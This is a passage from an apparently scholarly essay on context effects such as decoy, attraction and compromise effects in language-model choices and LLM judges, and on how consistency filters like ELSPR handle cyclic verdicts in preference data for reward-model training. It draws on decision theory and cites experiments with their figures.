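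The same difficulty arises when researchers vary a language model's task instead of its options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million pairwise choices, such as which of two countries has cooler people. The models made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in only 3 of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive.

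A model that picks a different country for Reddit might have different preferences in that setting, or it might have the same preferences and be guessing what the user wants to post there. Trhlik and colleagues left separating the two to later work. An experimenter could approach this as with the origin of D, by keeping the Reddit task and both countries fixed and changing only the description of the user's opinions in the prompt.

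## When alternatives change the option, the standard or the precision of comparison

The customer who switched from fish to steak had learned something about the kitchen. A chooser can also have good reason to switch without learning anything new about the options. Adding an option can change what it means to choose one of the others. The task may be to judge an answer relative to everything else on the list. And a judge that measures quality poorly may do better when it has more to compare. Each of these reasons can justify some context effects, but not as many as its defenders hope.

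### The last apple

In a well-known example from Sen, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). The guest would enjoy the apple but leaves it for someone else. If the basket also held a second apple (z), the guest would take y. Choosing x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z} violates contraction consistency, but few people would call the guest confused.

The second apple changes how taking the first one affects other people, because the next person can still have an apple. The guest learns nothing new about the first apple.

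Politeness can also make choices intransitive. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a guest whose host offers two desserts and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, takes the small one to be polite.

If Sen is right that consistency can't be judged from choices alone, a developer who finds that a model picked Y over X, but picked X when a third option was added, has not necessarily found an error. Whether the switch is an error depends on the purpose of the choice.

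The apple defence applies mostly to models that act, some of which face choices like the guest's. An agent that books meeting rooms might leave the last large room for other teams, but take a large room when two are free. A judge comparing the vaccine answers faces no such choice, because picking X takes nothing away from anyone, and X is exactly as long and as accurate with D on the list as without it.

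### How far redescription can go

Many decision theorists reply that the guest was consistent. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" are different outcomes, and the guest ranks taking nothing between them. When the outcomes are described this way, one ranking explains every choice. The same reply can apply to Broome's traveller, who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when mountaineering is the alternative.

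If every redescription of an option is allowed, a consistency condition rules out nothing, a danger Broome himself saw. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates it with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of some of these companies when he sees them next to certain others. His cycle disappears if he claims that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are two outcomes. Anyone can do this with any set of choices. An attraction effect would also stop being a violation, because "X with D on the list" would no longer be the same option as X.

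Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would make outcomes different under this rule, but Herb's aversions presumably would not.

Filipović thinks this line is too hard to draw. Suppose the traveller would spend an evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, but would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see some. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to treat the evening after the rejected trip as a different option, Herb's hatred seems to be one too, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected option. To decide whether such a feeling counts, one would already need to know whether the preference is rational, which the principle was supposed to settle.

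Another philosopher, James Dreier, proposed asking the traveller to choose between mountaineering and staying at home as it would be if Rome had been the alternative, a choice that could never arise. A traveller who prefers that version of home cares about what was turned down, so the cycle is excusable. Mamou answers with a second traveller who has the same cycle for a different reason. Going to Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test because she loves skiing and would choose the mountains over any version of home, but her reason for the cycle is as good as the first traveller's.

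Mamou concludes that standard decision theory can't determine which description is right, because it starts from a description assumed to contain everything the agent cares about. Filipović would rather give up redescription and accept that conditions such as transitivity hold only in some domains.

Filipović's proposal suits AI models fairly well. A developer can demand contraction consistency from a model that checks facts without demanding it from one that books the last meeting room. The emptiness problem is also less severe for a developer than for a philosopher who holds that no preference is irrational in itself, because the developer's purpose for the model determines which differences count. Even Herb's purpose rules out his feelings about a pairing, since they don't improve his return.

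Redescriptions can also be checked in practice, because one worth taking seriously refers to a feature that can change while the list of options stays the same. The polite guest should take the last apple in the basket if told that there is a full bowl in the kitchen, and the booking agent should take the last large room if told that no other team needs a room that day. "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" refers to no such feature, so it can't be tested this way. The check doesn't settle how to treat feelings like the traveller's silliness, but few developers want a judge's verdict to depend on feelings about the answers it rejected.

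### Requests that refer to the other options

Some requests are about the whole list. An editor might want the pitch least like the others, and a teacher who grades on a curve reports where each essay stands in the class. If the request mentions the alternatives, a judge that ignores them makes a mistake.

In the vaccine example, much depends on the request. X scores (8, 4) for accuracy and brevity, and Y scores (4, 8). Under all four requests in the table, X and Y tie when they are the only answers. The added answer is either D, at (7, 3), or the extremely long Z, at (10, 1).

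| Request | Correct shift when D is added | Correct shift when Z is added |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better, weighing accuracy and brevity equally? | none | none |
| Which answer is least like the others? | towards Y | towards Y |
| Which answer beats the most rivals, counted separately on each criterion? | towards X | none |
| Which answer has the smallest worst shortfall from the best score on the list? | none | towards X |

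For the request about equal weights, X and Y total 12 each regardless of the other options. For the request about likeness, D and Z are both closer to X than to Y, so Y becomes the odd one out. A judge that moved ten points towards X when D was added would be wrong on both requests, because it should not have moved on the first and should have moved towards Y on the second. The same judge would be right to favour X if the request were to count how many rivals each option beats.

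The request about shortfalls is one way to make "the least bad option" precise. In ordinary use, the phrase means the best of a poor lot, and adding a worse answer can't change which one is best. But suppose the judge doesn't know whether the reader will care only about accuracy or only about brevity, and wants to minimize the largest possible shortfall from the best answer available. With two answers, X falls 4 points short on brevity and Y falls 4 short on accuracy. Adding Z raises the best accuracy score to 10. Y's largest shortfall grows to 6 while X's stays at 4, so X is now the better of the two. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and it produces a compromise effect without an attraction effect.

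A preference for avoiding large shortfalls also fits a result from the recruiter study that rescaling the qualifications could not explain. Candidate A has 3 years of experience on one qualification and 6 in patient care, while B has 6 and 3, so neither is more than 3 years behind the other on either qualification. After a candidate with 1 and 8 years applies, A is still at most 3 years behind the best on each, but B is 5 years behind in patient care. A recruiter who wanted to avoid large shortfalls would therefore pick A, as GPT-4 tended to. The decoy with 2 and 5 years doesn't change the best score on either qualification, so the attraction effect in the same study needs another explanation.

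Most people don't make such requests, which weakens this defence. Someone who asks for the better explanation of vaccines will usually read one answer and never see the others. It doesn't help that reader to know that the answer beat D twice or trailed Z by less than Y did. The verdicts also don't carry over to other lists. "X over Y" may be correct when Z is present and the request is about shortfalls, but a developer who stores it as a plain preference for X changes its meaning.

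A judge can justify using a comparative standard if the request specifies one or if its purpose clearly implies one, as when a developer wants five varied answers to display together. An instruction to pick the best answer neither specifies nor clearly implies a comparative standard.

### Comparison as a remedy for noise

Even if the options and the judge's standard stay fixed, D might be useful because the judge measures the options poorly. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) develops this argument for people choosing between gambles.

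In an experiment by Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The expected values are $9.96 and $10.05, which few people can work out reliably in their heads. It is much easier to see that the first gamble is better than a decoy offering a 78% chance of $10, because it has both a higher probability and a larger prize. Wedell showed people the same two gambles twice, each time with a decoy that was clearly worse than a different one of the two. About 20% of the time, people chose the gamble that dominated the decoy on both occasions, so they switched gambles when the decoy changed.

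Howes and colleagues model a chooser that combines a noisy estimate of each gamble's value with simple comparisons of which gamble has the higher chance of winning and which has the larger prize. The chooser also knows how chances and prizes are usually distributed, and picks the gamble with the highest expected value given all this information. In simulations, this chooser earned more than one that relied on noisy estimates alone, and it showed attraction, compromise and similarity effects. When the estimates contained no noise, the two choosers earned the same and the attraction effect disappeared.

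With its settings fitted to Wedell's data, the model's predictions were off by 1.2 percentage points on average. The model predicted that a control decoy, placed to favour neither gamble, would have no effect.

A stripped-down case shows why a comparison with D can matter. Suppose a judge knows nothing about three answers except that X is better than D. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, all equally likely beforehand. X is above D in three of them:

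- X, Y, D
- X, D, Y
- Y, X, D.

X is above Y in two of these three, so the chance that X is better than Y has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. An answer that has beaten another answer is more likely to be good than one that hasn't been compared with any.

The calculation works only if D could have turned out better than X. If someone made D by spoiling a copy of X, X was certain to win that comparison whether or not it was better than Y, so the chance that X is better than Y stays at 1/2. Researchers who study decoys nearly always build them this way. Howes and colleagues relate their result to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the right choice depends on how the host decides which door to open. Their argument can justify habitually using comparisons if most menus contain options that nobody planted. It doesn't show that following a planted decoy improves the choice, although doing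 so doesn't make it worse when X and Y are worth the same.

Whether the habit helps also depends on the options. If high chances of winning always came with low prizes, so that every gamble was worth the same, beating a decoy would not be evidence of a gamble's value. In the simulations, the effect reversed in that extreme case but changed little until the correlation between chances and prizes fell below about −0.9. For a judge of written answers, the equivalent would be if every gain in accuracy came with an equal loss of brevity.

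If noise causes the shift, the shift should shrink when one option is clearly better, because a rough estimate is then enough to identify it. Howes and colleagues cite evidence that the human attraction effect weakens as the gap in expected value grows. They can also explain why it weakens under time pressure, by assuming that people in a hurry make more mistakes in the simple comparisons.

Under the theory, when a language model reasons before answering, the reasoning should reduce the effect if it makes the estimates more precise, but increase the effect if it only improves the comparisons.

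The strength of this defence is that experimenters can check its claim about accuracy wherever the right answer is known. The evidence from Jev is mixed, since reading the whole list made Jev more accurate but unrelated labels made it less accurate.

### Slot machines and relative value

Comparisons can also make choices worse. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had models choose between imaginary slot machines to win as much money as possible. The eight machines were in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Individual payouts stayed within a dollar or two of the average. Over 20 rounds, the models saw what both machines in a pair had paid. They then chose between machines from different pairs, with the full record of payouts still in the prompt.

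The revealing choices were between a machine that had been the better of its pair and one that paid more but had been the worse of its pair. One example is the choice between the $18 machine, which had always been next to the $15 one, and the $21 machine, which had always been next to the $24 one. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which each model picked the machine that paid more.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 Turbo, $18 or $21 | GPT-4 Turbo, $18 or $33 | Llama 2 70B, $18 or $21 | Llama 2 70B, $18 or $33 |
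|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain record of payouts | 17% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Record that also states the difference within each pair | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Each payout on its own line, without round numbers | 87% | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| Plain record, and the model first estimates its winnings | 97% | 100% | 80% | 97% |

With the plain record, GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the machine that paid $3 less. Llama 2 had no significant bias until the record included explicit comparisons, and then it usually turned down an extra $15. The bias disappeared in both models when they had to estimate how much each machine would pay before choosing. Asking how they felt about each machine made little difference to their choices.

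This isn't a context effect in the strict sense, because each final choice set contained only two machines and the other pairs came earlier. But it bears on the argument from noise. The chooser in the model by Howes and colleagues adds comparisons to its estimates because it can't improve the estimates themselves. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 could improve theirs, since every payout was in the prompt and they chose well once they had to write an estimate down. The fact that an $18 machine paid more than a $15 machine doesn't justify choosing it over a machine that reliably pays $21.

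Hayes and colleagues ran the experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, and told the models in the plain condition to choose without explaining their reasoning. A 2026 model that reasons by default might make the estimates without being asked. The results suggest asking a model that judges answers to assess each one before choosing. If adding D still changes the verdict after those assessments, without making it more accurate, noise does little to justify the change.

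### Counting beaten rivals

A judge might follow the rule of counting rivals beaten on each criterion even if no one asked it to. With only X and Y on the list, X beats Y on accuracy and Y beats X on brevity, so they tie at 1 each. When D is added, X beats both rivals on accuracy and beats D on brevity, for a total of 3. Y beats both rivals on brevity and neither on accuracy, for a total of 2, so X now wins and the rule produces an attraction effect. If Z is added instead, X beats Y on accuracy and Z on brevity, while Y beats both rivals on brevity, so X and Y tie at 2 each and there is no compromise effect.

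This is the Borda count again, with criteria in place of voters. It explains how a judge could favour X, but it gives no reason to think that X is better, because it discards the size of every difference. X and Y still score 12 points each, and a judge that knows those scores doesn't need to know how many rivals each one beat.

The count makes sense for a judge that can see only the order of the answers. Suppose all scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely and nobody planted any of the answers. The highest of three scores then averages 7.5, the middle one 5 and the lowest 2.5. With D on the list, X is highest on accuracy and in the middle on brevity, so its expected total is 12.5. Y is lowest on accuracy and highest on brevity, so its expected total is 10. This is the most extreme form of the argument from noise, and it fails for the same two reasons. The judge may know more than the order,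 and someone may have planted D.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, build a similar count into a model of choice probabilities. Each criterion attracts some amount of attention, g, between 0 and 1. An option's rank score, V, is the number of options it beats on a criterion, plus one. With two criteria and n options on menu A,

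P(x; A) = [g₁V₁(x) + g₂V₂(x)] / [n(n + 1)].

The remaining probability is the chance of choosing nothing. Suppose attention is 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity. When only X and Y are available, the model predicts a 33% chance of choosing X and a 37% chance of choosing Y. When D is added, it predicts 28% for X, 25% for Y and 17% for D, so X becomes more likely to be chosen than Y. This reversal happens whenever accuracy gets less attention than brevity but more than half as much.

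Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that their model can't make a middle option the most popular of three. If X ranks second on both criteria, its score is the average of the two extremes' scores, so it can't exceed both. They also describe a rule that gives special credit only for first place. That rule produces no attraction effect unless the relevant criteria change, because D never comes first on any criterion.

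The counting model has two weaknesses as an account of the experiments. First, X overtakes Y, but X's share falls from 33% to 28%. Adding a third option to a pair can never raise an existing option's share in this model. A top rank receives two thirds of the attention to a criterion in a pair but only half among three options, and a bottom rank receives one third in a pair and at most one third among three. Regularity therefore holds in exactly the case where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it as recruiters. Second, the model gives D 17% of the choices, whereas the students in the original experiment hardly ever picked decoys.

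A judge that names the answer with the highest count avoids both problems, and its behaviour would be easy to recognise. How far D falls below X wouldn't matter as long as the order stayed the same. A second decoy like D would widen X's lead from one point to two. A decoy that was worse than X on both criteria would help X more than one that was worse on one and equal on the other. People don't behave quite like this. In the original experiment, the decoys that helped most were worse than the target only on its weak attribute.

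Counting also doesn't explain GPT-4's behaviour as a recruiter, because GPT-4 showed a compromise effect too. Basu Mallik and colleagues note that a compromise effect would require treating ranks non-linearly. One example is multiplying the expected scores instead of adding them, which suits gambles because a gamble's value is the chance of winning times the prize. A middle option then scores 5 × 5 = 25, and an extreme one scores 7.5 × 2.5, or about 19.

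A recruiter might also multiply, reasoning that a nurse who is weak at either part of the job is a poor hire. But the recruiter in the study could see the actual years of experience, and multiplying those gives 18 for both A and B, regardless of who else applies.

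## What consistency filters remove from preference data

If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model that gives each answer one score must get at least one of the three verdicts wrong. Many developers therefore run a consistency filter on their preference data before training, which drops or relabels verdicts that conflict with a single ranking. The filter uses only the pattern of verdicts, so it can delete well-founded judgments as well as careless mistakes.

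*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large pipeline that includes a consistency filter. The pipeline searches for cycles and near ties, and keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a trusted reward model and with either a second reward model or a set of LLM judges. In a test of human agreement, the pipeline's labels scored 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The pipeline also used human checks and a search for examples like those the model got wrong, so these figures don't show how much the filter contributed.

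### How ELSPR works

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tested a filter on its own. They wanted to train a small judge to imitate a large one, Qwen2.5-Max, and suspected that the small judge would also pick up the large one's contradictions. Their filter has five steps:

1. For each question, take answers from 14 language models and have Qwen2.5-Max compare every pair twice, once in each order. This gives 91 pairs and 182 verdicts.
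2. Draw a graph with a point for each answer and an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair. If the winner changes with the order, draw arrows both ways, which counts as a tie.
3. Find each group of answers in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other and back again. Every cycle lies inside such a group.
4. Within each group, erase the arrows and rank the answers by their number of wins, with a tie counting as a win for both. Answers with equal numbers become ties.
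5. Delete every original verdict that doesn't match the new graph.

Suppose the true order of four answers is P, Q, R, S, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers S to P. All four answers then belong to one group, in which P and Q have two wins each and R and S have one each. The filter deletes the mistaken verdict, but it also deletes the correct verdicts for P over Q and R over S because it treats those pairs as ties, leaving only three of the six pairs.

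Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use a rule that deletes fewer verdicts. They look for the largest set of verdicts that fits a single ranking, which in this example means deleting only the verdict that prefers S over P. Finding that set exactly is computationally hard in general, so they approximate it.

### More consistency, little more agreement

ELSPR removed about 20% of the verdicts. For each of five sets of questions, Yu and colleagues then trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and another on the filtered data. They tested these judges on answers from seven other models. Their inconsistency score is the share of answers in a linked group of three or more, excluding groups made up entirely of ties. Filtering lowered the average score from 64.28% to 50.50%.

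When each judge was tested on the question set it had trained on, judges trained on the filtered data scored 46.7%, compared with an average of 59.9% for judges trained on all the data. The smaller dataset doesn't explain this drop, because judges still averaged 60.1% when the researchers deleted 20% of the verdicts at random.

Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The human labels cover about 650 questions, so the gain is about four questions. If two judges differ on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their agreement rates is about 1.2 points, twice the gain. Yu and colleagues did not report human agreement for the judges trained after random deletion, so the gain cannot be attributed to the choice of which verdicts to delete.

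The small judge becomes more consistent partly because it learns from examples that fit a ranking and then produces more of them. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would have no cycles. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-Max, agreed with people 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than the filtered judges did, even though it was far less consistent, with an inconsistency score of 67.96%.

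None of this shows that the filter did harm. The judges' agreement with humans did not fall on any of the five question sets, even though the judges had a fifth less data. A real improvement might also be hard to see on this test. Yu and colleagues cite 65.7% agreement between human annotators on such tasks, so the judges may already be near the ceiling. The test used two answers per question, so it could not show whether filtering changed how the judges handle longer lists.

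### What counts as inconsistent

The ELSPR inconsistency score can be high even when a judge follows a clear ranking. Suppose a judge compares seven answers and gets every pair right except neighbours in the ranking, which it can't tell apart. For those pairs it picks whichever answer is shown first, so they count as ties. The ties link the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and so on, which puts all seven in one group and makes the score 100%.

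ELSPR removes at least one of the two verdicts on any pair whose winner changes with the order of the responses, since both verdicts can't match the new graph. Part of the deleted 20% is therefore position bias, which few people would want to keep. Yu and colleagues do not report how large that part is.

Other studies count more narrowly. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers, counts only strict cycles among three answers. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small AI judges rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. They report strict cycles separately from violations that involve ties. The judges and tasks also differ between studies, so the definitions explain only part of the spread in the table.

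| Study | What counts as inconsistent | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | an answer in a group linked by cycles or order-dependent ties | 68% for Qwen2.5-Max |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | a set of four answers that contains a cycle | 5.0% for GPT-5.2, 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | three answers that form a cycle | 4.7% for GPT-4o, 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 |
| Brocai and Becker | three answers that form a cycle | 0.0% for all six judges |

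Brocai and Becker did find violations involving ties. In 4% to 29% of triples, the judge rated A and B as tied and B and C as tied, but preferred one of A and C to the other. This would happen if the judge couldn't detect the small differences between A and B and between B and C, but could detect their sum between A and C.

They also checked whether consistency predicts how well a judge's ranking matches the human one. Across 12 combinations of judge and task, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on pairs that people had placed far apart. The correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which was not statistically significant with so few data points. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for only 22% of pairs when the order changed, yet it matched the teachers' ranking about as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which kept its verdict for 78%.

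This may explain why ELSPR changed agreement with people so little. If most of the deleted verdicts concern answers of nearly equal quality, deleting them has little effect on the ranking. But attraction and compromise effects also occur mainly between closely matched options, because a decoy can do little to change a strong preference. A filter that mostly deletes close calls therefore removes data from the comparisons where the other options matter most.

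### A cycle that follows one rule

Some cycles come from a rule that the judge applies in the same way every time. Take three answers with scores for accuracy, brevity and friendliness:

- A = (3, 1, 2)
- B = (2, 3, 1)
- C = (1, 2, 3).

Suppose the judge decides each pair by the attribute on which the two answers differ most. B beats A on brevity, C beats B on friendliness, and A beats C on accuracy. Each answer has one win, so ELSPR treats all three pairs as ties. The judge had to name a winner each time, so none of its verdicts match the ties, and the filter drops all six (three pairs, each in two orders).

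Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose of the labels. Each answer's scores add up to 6, so someone who weighs the attributes equally would call every pair a tie and have no use for the verdicts. Someone who thinks one large difference matters more than two small ones would want to keep them. Yu and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which the judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of three criteria. Applied to these answers, that rule reverses every verdict, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The filter deletes either cycle, although the two come from opposite standards.

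The filter proposed by Liu, Zhang and colleagues would keep two of the three verdicts, and which two would depend on how it breaks ties. If it put A first, it would delete B's win over A and assign rewards of 1 to A, 0 to C and −1 to B. It would then strictly rank three answers that the judge's rule treats alike. The researchers justify deletion by assuming that most cycles come from random errors, which is false here.

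A reward model that scores each answer separately could not have used these verdicts anyway, but a general preference model, which takes both answers as input, can. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this on data much like the example, in which three answers beat one another in a cycle, each winning on a different attribute, and a fourth beat all three. Models trained on these data first learned to pick the fourth answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%. They then learned the cycle, and accuracy rose towards 100%. A model with only two internal dimensions never learned the cycle. The researchers built the cycles deliberately, so the result shows that models can learn such patterns but does not show how common they are.

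Recording a verdict for each attribute would also save the information. The order is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on friendliness. None of these orders contains a cycle. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Blackwell* that asking an LLM judge about each criterion separately reduced cycles without eliminating them, so combining criteria can't be the only cause of cycles.

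### Telling the causes apart

A consistency filter may delete random errors, disagreement between people, or the effects of a standard that varies with the pair. One verdict per pair isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but repeated verdicts can be. For example, many people, or many runs of a model, could judge each pair in the cycle "A beats C, C beats B, B beats A", with each answer shown first equally often.

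If there is one true ranking and errors occur less than half the time, most verdicts on each pair will follow that ranking, so the majority verdicts can't form a cycle. If people have different but fixed rankings, the majority verdicts can form a cycle, but the shares of people who agree with each of the three verdicts in a cycle can't add up to more than 200%, because any ranking agrees with at most two of them. A judge that changes its standard from pair to pair can exceed that limit. Under the rule about the largest difference, all three shares are 100%.

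The test doesn't need much data. If each share is 80%, the total is 240%, and with 30 verdicts per pair its standard error is about 13 percentage points. Ninety verdicts would then be enough to rule out a mix of fixed rankings. The same mix of people has to judge all three pairs, or differences between groups could push the total over the limit.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports repeated verdicts from seven open models on pairs drawn from sets of 50 items. The questions included which city has more people, which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus independent noise, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than noise could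 explain, even when the wording of the prompt and the order of the items stayed fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each verdict comes from one of several rankings, and it often predicted new verdicts better than a single ranking did. But a structured cycle can still be a mistake. Describing OLMo 3 7B's verdicts on city populations took the equivalent of almost five rankings, although only one ranking is correct. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as another possible cause of cycles, but they modelled only the mix of rankings.

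Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, also argue that the contradictions don't look like ordinary noise. They had three small language models decide which of two households needed housing help more, or which of two emergency patients to see first. In a standard noise model with evenly spaced items, the share of triples that form a cycle falls as the list grows, because most items are too far apart to confuse. In the language models' verdicts, that share stayed about the same.

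That comparison can't show whether the cycles came from noise, because the researchers made their shorter lists by drawing cases at random from one pool. On average, a random sample has the same share of cyclic triples as the whole pool, whatever produced the cycles, so ordinary noise would have given the same flat line.

Their comparison between models is more informative. When the models ranked 698 families, about 5% of triples formed cycles in Qwen's verdicts and about 3% in Llama's. Yet Qwen's rankings were more stable: they correlated at 0.93 between two runs, compared with 0.88 for Llama's. A judge whose verdicts form the same cycles each time would produce this pattern, though the researchers compared only final rankings, not individual verdicts.

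When labels come from several people, a filter can also remove evidence that they disagree. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry assumption "data wasteful" because a model that doesn't make this assumption can use everyone's labels, even when their pooled preferences form a cycle.

### Context effects vanish before the filter runs

Pairwise verdicts can be transitive even if adding a decoy would change them. Therefore, no filter can find attraction or compromise effects in data collected as pairs, and a low rate of cycles is not evidence that the judge is free of these effects.

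Longer lists show which alternatives the annotator saw, but a developer who splits them into pairs discards that information. If an annotator picks X from X, Y and D, the resulting pairs are X over Y and X over D, and the first pair doesn't show that D was also on the list.

In the vaccine example, suppose 100 verdicts on X and Y alone split 50–50, and 100 verdicts on X, Y and D split 60–40 in favor of X over Y. Once the three-way verdicts are converted into pairs, the dataset has 110 verdicts for X over Y and 90 for Y over X, plus 60 for X over D and 40 for Y over D. The majorities rank the answers X, Y, D, with no cycle. The attraction effect now looks like a mild general preference for X.

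A filter that keeps only verdicts consistent with that ranking then deletes all 90 verdicts for Y over X, including the 50 from judges who never saw D. This makes the context effect much larger, because every remaining verdict favors X, even though judges were evenly split when X and Y were the only options.

### Labels that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer annotation questions without having any preference to report, which would be a reason to discard more labels. In one dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

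The researchers looked at 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same reply. They judged that 57% reflected no real preference, because the content gave people nothing to have a view about, and that 32% reflected a preference the person constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' view of what people could care about.

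Ghafouri and colleagues list irrelevant alternatives among the influences on constructed preferences, so context effects belong in that category. They regard labels that reflect constructed preferences as weak evidence, and recommend asking better questions and interpreting the labels cautiously. They reserve deletion or down-weighting mainly for labels that reflect no preference.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change which prompts the majority judges harmful. In a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators may have better judgment, or they may just use the top of the scale, where scores have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether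 such filtering produces a better reward model. They also point out that consistency checks can't detect when two annotators consistently apply different meanings of "helpful".

### Changing how people are asked

A developer can try to collect labels that fit the training method instead of cleaning them afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) with people who compared two paths of a vehicle on a small map. Everyone first learned how many points each event was worth. One rule for comparing paths added up the points along each, while another measured how far each fell short of the best possible play.

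Showing people the relevant number beside each path moved their choices towards that rule, and so did training them to work out the number themselves. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. When people trained on one game and then judged another, they carried over the simpler rule of adding up points but not the harder one, perhaps because learning both the rule and a new game had tired them.

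People trained to add up points followed the assumed rule more closely than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to comparatively poor play. As with ELSPR, preference data can become more consistent without becoming more useful.

The study did not involve chatbot answers, but people who annotate them could get similar help. They could score each answer before seeing the next, which would limit a decoy's influence, or name the attribute that decided each verdict. In the example with A, B and C, naming the attribute would have revealed the rule behind the cycle.

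### Alternatives to deleting verdicts

The simplest alternative is to keep every verdict and average out the contradictions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces performance only slightly. On Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, a model trained with their filter scored 52.9, while one trained with Elo ratings, which smooth out contradictions without deleting verdicts, scored 52.0, each with a reported margin of 1.1.

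Zhang and colleagues go further by training directly on cyclic verdicts. For each prompt, their method finds the criterion on which the current model does worst relative to a reference model, and trains the model to improve on it. In their tests, the resulting models did better than the alternatives on both general chat and instruction following. Methods like this don't need the verdicts to fit a single ranking, which removes one of the main reasons to filter.

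Developers can also keep more of the information they already have, including all the answers on each list, their order, where each one came from, and who or what judged them. With the full lists, they can check whether X's share rises when D is present. If they know where each answer came from, they can also check whether D was an independent sample or a reworded copy of X, which determines whether D's agreement with X was evidence. They would have to save this record before splitting the lists into pairs, because the lists can't be rebuilt from the pairs alone.

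Repeated labels cost more, but a developer doesn't need them for every pair. A filter could flag the groups that contain cycles, and the developer could collect extra labels only for those. Cycles that disappear after 30 labels per pair were probably noise. Those that persist are worth examining before anyone deletes them.

Graded labels can resolve a contradiction without deleting comparisons because they record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3 points, and C beats A by 1 point. Counting wins produces a three-way tie, so ELSPR would drop all three comparisons. The scores that best fit the margins (by least squares) put A above C by 1.3 points, with B halfway between. However, adding label options doesn't guarantee more consistency. When Yu and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-Max to declare ties, its average inconsistency score rose from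 68% to 77%.

A developer can limit a filter to shifts that someone has shown to be errors. A verdict that changes when the same two answers swap places is a good target, because the order doesn't affect their quality. So is a verdict that changes with a candidate's pronoun, or one that favours an answer with a planted factual mistake. The developer would leave other contradictions in the data until there was evidence about their cause.

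Yu and colleagues' design could test whether this narrower filter is enough. It would need four versions of the training data: all the verdicts, a random 80%, the verdicts without order reversals, and the verdicts left after the full ELSPR filter. If judges trained on the last two versions agreed with people equally often, deleting the remaining cycles would have had no benefit. Detecting a difference of 0.6 points would take about 11,000 questions instead of 650, assuming again that the judges differ on 10% of them. Some questions should have three or more answers, so that the test could also detect any harm to how the judges handle longer lists.
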